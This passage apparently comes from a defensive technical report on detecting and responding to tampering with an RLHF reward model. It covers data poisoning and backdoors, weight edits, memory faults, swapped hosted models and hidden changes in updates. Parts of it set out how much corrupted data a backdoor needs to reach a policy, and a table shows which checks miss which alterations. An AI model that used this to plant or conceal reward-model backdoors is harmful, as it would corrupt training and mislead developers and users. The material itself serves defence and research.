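In run A, 1% of the saved responses recommend the product and score 0.5 too high, so the average error is 0.005 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. Once 60% of the policy's responses recommend the product, $C$ is about 6, so the bound is 0.30. The true average error is also 0.30, which is 60 times the average error on the saved responses. The company can avoid this underestimate by adding recent responses from each run to its checks.

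A reward model can also do damage without ranking any pair wrongly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. This variance measures how widely the scores of a policy's likely responses are spread. Halving every score gap would leave accuracy unchanged but cut the variance to a quarter, which would raise this minimum time by 59%. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as some training programs do, would undo the change. Comparing the score gaps with previously saved ones would detect the change.

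Razin and colleagues also prove that one reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Finding that run A is healthy therefore doesn't show that runs B and C are.

Some reward model errors are harmless, and some even help. Shang and colleagues show that an inflated score usually has little effect if it is still below the policy's average. Policies can get stuck on mediocre responses that they already write often, and scoring those responses too low can push training towards better ones. Improvement on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a policy's reward model is intact.

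No general rule converts the size of a reward error into the size of a policy error. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that the effect on the policy may depend on the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy. To find out what an alteration would do to a particular run, the company can briefly train one copy of the policy with each version of the reward model and compare the results.

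### Experiments with corrupted reward models

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) corrupted reward models by altering 1% of their training examples. They used two model sizes (0.1 billion and 7 billion weights), four datasets and two kinds of trigger, which gave 16 corrupted models. When the trigger was present, the models preferred the wrong response in 82% to 91% of tests.

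Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.5 to 3.0 points in 15 of the 16 models and rose by 5.2 points in the other, though that figure may be a misprint. An auditor comparing total scores from two different sets of 2,000 pairs would probably notice only the largest of these drops. Shen and colleagues doubt that such corruption is practical, because most institutions select and guard their training data carefully.

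Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with their backdoored reward models. Corrupting 0.5% of the data had been enough to compromise the reward model, but the policy learned the harmful behaviour only when about 5% was corrupt. With 4% corrupt, the reward model preferred the harmful response in about 70% of the triggered pairs, yet the policies trained on it still behaved safely.

A team that tests only its policies could therefore miss a badly corrupted reward model, and the problem might then appear in a later run with different settings. At 3%, the backdoor reached the policy when training went through the prompts twice instead of once, or when the corrupted examples all concerned one topic. Testing the reward model directly avoids waiting for such a run to reveal the problem. These experiments used the same prompts for both stages of training, so the policy encountered the trigger while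 it was learning. A run whose prompts never contain the trigger would have less chance to learn the behaviour.

*GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors in RLHF that also respond to triggers absent from the training data, so searching for a single trigger phrase now seems less adequate. A search should cover whole types of prompt, such as angry messages, and include a review of the preference data.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for triggered inputs inside one of Rando and Tramèr's reward models. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A classifier using these features distinguished triggered pairs from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 54.3% using the raw activations. Suppressing the most suspicious features restored the correct preference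 in 95.1% of triggered pairs and kept it in 95.6% of ordinary ones.

The classifier learned from examples that contained the trigger, so it can't find an unknown backdoor by itself. It becomes useful after an incident, when the team has examples and wants to search its logs for more. But if the classifier wrongly flags 7% of ordinary inputs, a million logged inputs will produce about 70,000 false alarms, so the team should read the most suspicious inputs first.

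### Signs in the trained policy

A trained policy contains indirect evidence of the scores it learned from. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the team compares two of them. The logarithm of the first ratio, called the implicit reward, shows how much more or less likely training made a response.

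Xie and colleagues tested this idea on five 7-billion-weight policies, each with a different backdoor. For each prompt, they compared the implicit rewards of one harmless and one harmful response. The harmful response had the higher reward for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with the other policies' triggers, and nearly 99% with the policy's own trigger.

This result confirms a known trigger but doesn't show how to find an unknown one. The researchers also used the true trigger to generate the harmful responses. Some policies reacted to other policies' triggers on more than half of the prompts, so an auditor should first measure how a policy reacts to harmless phrases of similar length.

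The company has an easier task because it can compare implicit rewards with scores from a trusted version of the reward model. Suppose the trusted version gives two responses the same score, but only one recommends the product. If run A has multiplied the odds of that response by 148, the difference in implicit reward is 5. Multiplying by β gives an apparent score gap of 0.5. The gap would be smaller in an unfinished run, and other training stages can also create gaps, so the team should average over many such pairs and use the policy from just before this stage as the reference.

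### What carries over to edited weights

Corrupting a reward model's training data and editing its finished weights can produce the same scores. The policy receives only scores, so two reward models that always give the same scores have the same effect on it. Ordinary benchmark accuracy is a poor way to detect a narrow change of either kind.

An edit to finished weights has no equivalent of 0.5% or 5% corrupted data, so nobody can infer from these experiments how large such an edit would have to be. The two methods also leave different traces, since corrupted data remain in the training set, where a reviewer can find them, while an edit made after training changes the file's hash.

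Direct edits sometimes have side effects that a benchmark can detect. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) edited five language models for a beneficial purpose, and their accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 3.4 points. These were not reward models, and a smaller edit might lower accuracy less, so the company shouldn't rely on such side effects to reveal a change.

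### Five ways the reward model could change

The table applies the checks from earlier sections to five versions of the case. "Possibly" means the result depends on the size of the change or on which inputs the company tests.

| Check | File altered after signing | File altered before signing | Memory fault | Host swaps the model | Announced update with an extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
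| Hash and signature at loading | Caught: the hash doesn't match | Missed: the signature covers the altered file | Missed: the stored file is intact | Missed: the company can't read the host's file | Missed: everyone expects a new hash |
| Benchmark total | Missed: a narrow change barely moves it | Missed: a narrow change barely moves it | Possibly: it shows severe damage | Possibly: it shows a much weaker model | Missed: the announced change hides it |
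| Fingerprint inputs and replayed scores | Possibly: the sample needs affected responses | Missed: the reference copy has the same change | Possibly: it depends on which bit flips | Caught: another model gives other scores | Missed: the new reference copy has the same change |
| Monitoring with saved scores | Possibly: the saved set needs affected responses | Missed: the saved scores come from the altered model | Possibly: only one server may be faulty | Caught: most scores move | Possibly: staff may dismiss the alarm |
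| Review against the last version and the training record | Caught: the file doesn't match the record | Possibly: repeated training steps expose it | Missed: it compares stored files | Missed: the company can't read the host's file | Possibly: it shows changes outside the announced matrices |
| Scan without a clean copy | Possibly: scanners find some backdoors | Possibly: scanners find some backdoors | Missed: the scanner loads the intact file | Missed: the scanner needs the weights | Possibly: scanners find some backdoors |
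| **What closes the gap** | Verify at every load and refuse a mismatch | Repeat the last training steps before signing | Use error-correcting memory and re-hash the loaded weights | Replay random scores, or require attestation or proofs | Repeat the last training steps and compare scores by subject |

**A file altered after signing** is the easiest case. *BadEngram* (2026) tested a signed list of hashes on a full-size model. The check accepted the original, rejected an altered copy and identified exactly the six altered weight arrays.

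If run A skips the signature check, replaying scores would probably still expose the alteration. If one response in 1,000 recommends the product and the company recalculates 10,000 scores, it should expect about ten affected responses, each with its score shifted by 0.5, far above the noise.

If the file was altered before the company signed it, several checks fail because the company's reference copy is itself wrong. Keeping last month's version as a second reference lets the company look for score changes that the training record doesn't explain. Repeating the last training steps exposes an edit made after training, but finding corrupt preference data requires reviewing the data.

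The effect of a memory fault depends on which bit it flips. Suppose a weight in the scalar head is 0.02, stored in bfloat16, and two responses have hidden states that differ by 1 at that position. Flipping the weight's lowest bit changes the score gap by about 0.0001, which has practically no effect on run A. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight so large that the scores are obviously wrong. Flipping another exponent bit changes the weight from 0.02 to 0.32, which moves the gap by 0.3 and multiplies the odds in run A by 20, while the scores still look plausible. Re-hashing the loaded weights detects all three changes.

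**The host swaps the model.** Only run C is at risk, and runs A and B can supply trusted copies for comparison. Almost any saved score will reveal a complete replacement. If the host sends only 1% of requests to a cheaper model, the company needs to replay about 300 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one of those. It should choose which requests to replay after the host has returned the scores.

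If the owner of a reward model doesn't want to share the weights, cryptographic proofs like those of *VRMaaS* can replace the replays. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. At 206 seconds each, 300 proofs would take the host about 17 hours, so they suit later audits better than live training. The proof doesn't cover the first step, which turns text into numbers, but the company can do that step itself.

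Suppose an announced update includes an extra change that raises the scores of responses recommending the product by 0.5. If the legitimate part of the update moves individual scores up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3, a gain of 0.5 in a single response wouldn't stand out. Across 100 such responses, the average change has a standard error of only 0.03 if the legitimate changes are independent, so the shared gain would be obvious. The company should therefore group the score changes by subject before it approves the update.

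### The checks in order of cost

The company can run the cheap checks constantly and save the expensive ones for new versions.

| Check | Approximate cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | 15 seconds for a 15-gigabyte file | Every time a server loads the model |
| Hash of the loaded weights | Similar, on a running server | Every hour and at random times |
| Saved responses and fingerprint inputs | 10,000 scores for 1,000 inputs scored ten times | Every day, for all three runs |
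| Replay of real scores | 10,000 scores per million at a rate of 1% | Throughout training |
| Comparison with last month's version | Subtracting the files, scoring responses with both versions and reading the largest changes | Before each release |
| Repeat of the last training steps | A small part of the training cost, plus software that gives identical results | Before signing each release |
| Scan for backdoors | Up to a day or more of computing for some scanners | When nobody can confirm where a version came from |

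The monthly review should still include a benchmark, because it shows whether the new version is any good. The company should save the individual scores for the next comparison.

Large training systems already use the first check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained on computers in many places. Each worker hashed the weights it downloaded and compared the result with the trainer's hash. If the hashes didn't match, the worker discarded the weights and tried the next checkpoint. A reward model has no newer checkpoint to try, so a server that finds a mismatch should refuse to give scores and alert the staff.

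### When a check raises an alarm

A hash mismatch almost always means that the file's bytes differ, so the company should immediately pause the runs that use the file. If a comparison of scores raises the alarm, staff can first repeat the comparison with new inputs and run the reference copy on the same type of server. If the difference persists, they should pause all three runs until they know which copies are affected. Pausing leaves expensive computers idle for a few hours, but continuing could mean training on bad scores and having to discard the work.

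Staff should next preserve the evidence. Restarting a server erases the weights in its memory, so they should copy those weights first. They should also save the stored file, its signature, the configuration, the software versions, the policy checkpoints and the logs of all scored responses. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which matter here because an intruder who could alter the weights might also be able to alter the logs. Someone who doesn't run the reward model should keep the copies.

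A few comparisons then narrow down the cause:

- If the stored file doesn't match the approved hash, somebody or something changed it after approval.
- If the file matches but the loaded weights have changed since loading, the cause is a memory fault or an intruder on the server.
- If both match but the scores differ from the reference copy's, the settings, the software or the hardware may have changed.
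- If the scores agree with the reference copy's but not with last month's version, the cause lies in the update or in something that happened before signing.

For run C, the company has to ask the host for the same evidence and can meanwhile move the scoring to its own servers.

Staff should then re-score past data with the last version they trust, starting with everything since the last successful check. This shows when the shift began, which responses it affected and how much the scores moved in each run. Scoring usually takes much less compute than training, so they can often re-score every response instead of a sample. If the earliest scores in that period look right, the last successful check was probably sound, but if they are wrong, staff need to re-score older data too.

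Each policy should return to its last checkpoint from before the first bad score. Suppose run A is at step 4,600 and re-scoring shows that the shift began at step 4,000. If the company saved a checkpoint at step 3,900, it loses 700 steps. Run C may have to go back to a different point, because the host could have loaded the altered file earlier or later. If re-scoring shows that the shift changed no scores in a run, that run can continue from where it stopped.

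Before restarting, the company should load a verified reward model and test the restored policies on the affected subject. It should also tell anyone else who uses the file, revoke the signing key if somebody may have misused it, and block the bad version by its hash, since its signature may still be valid.
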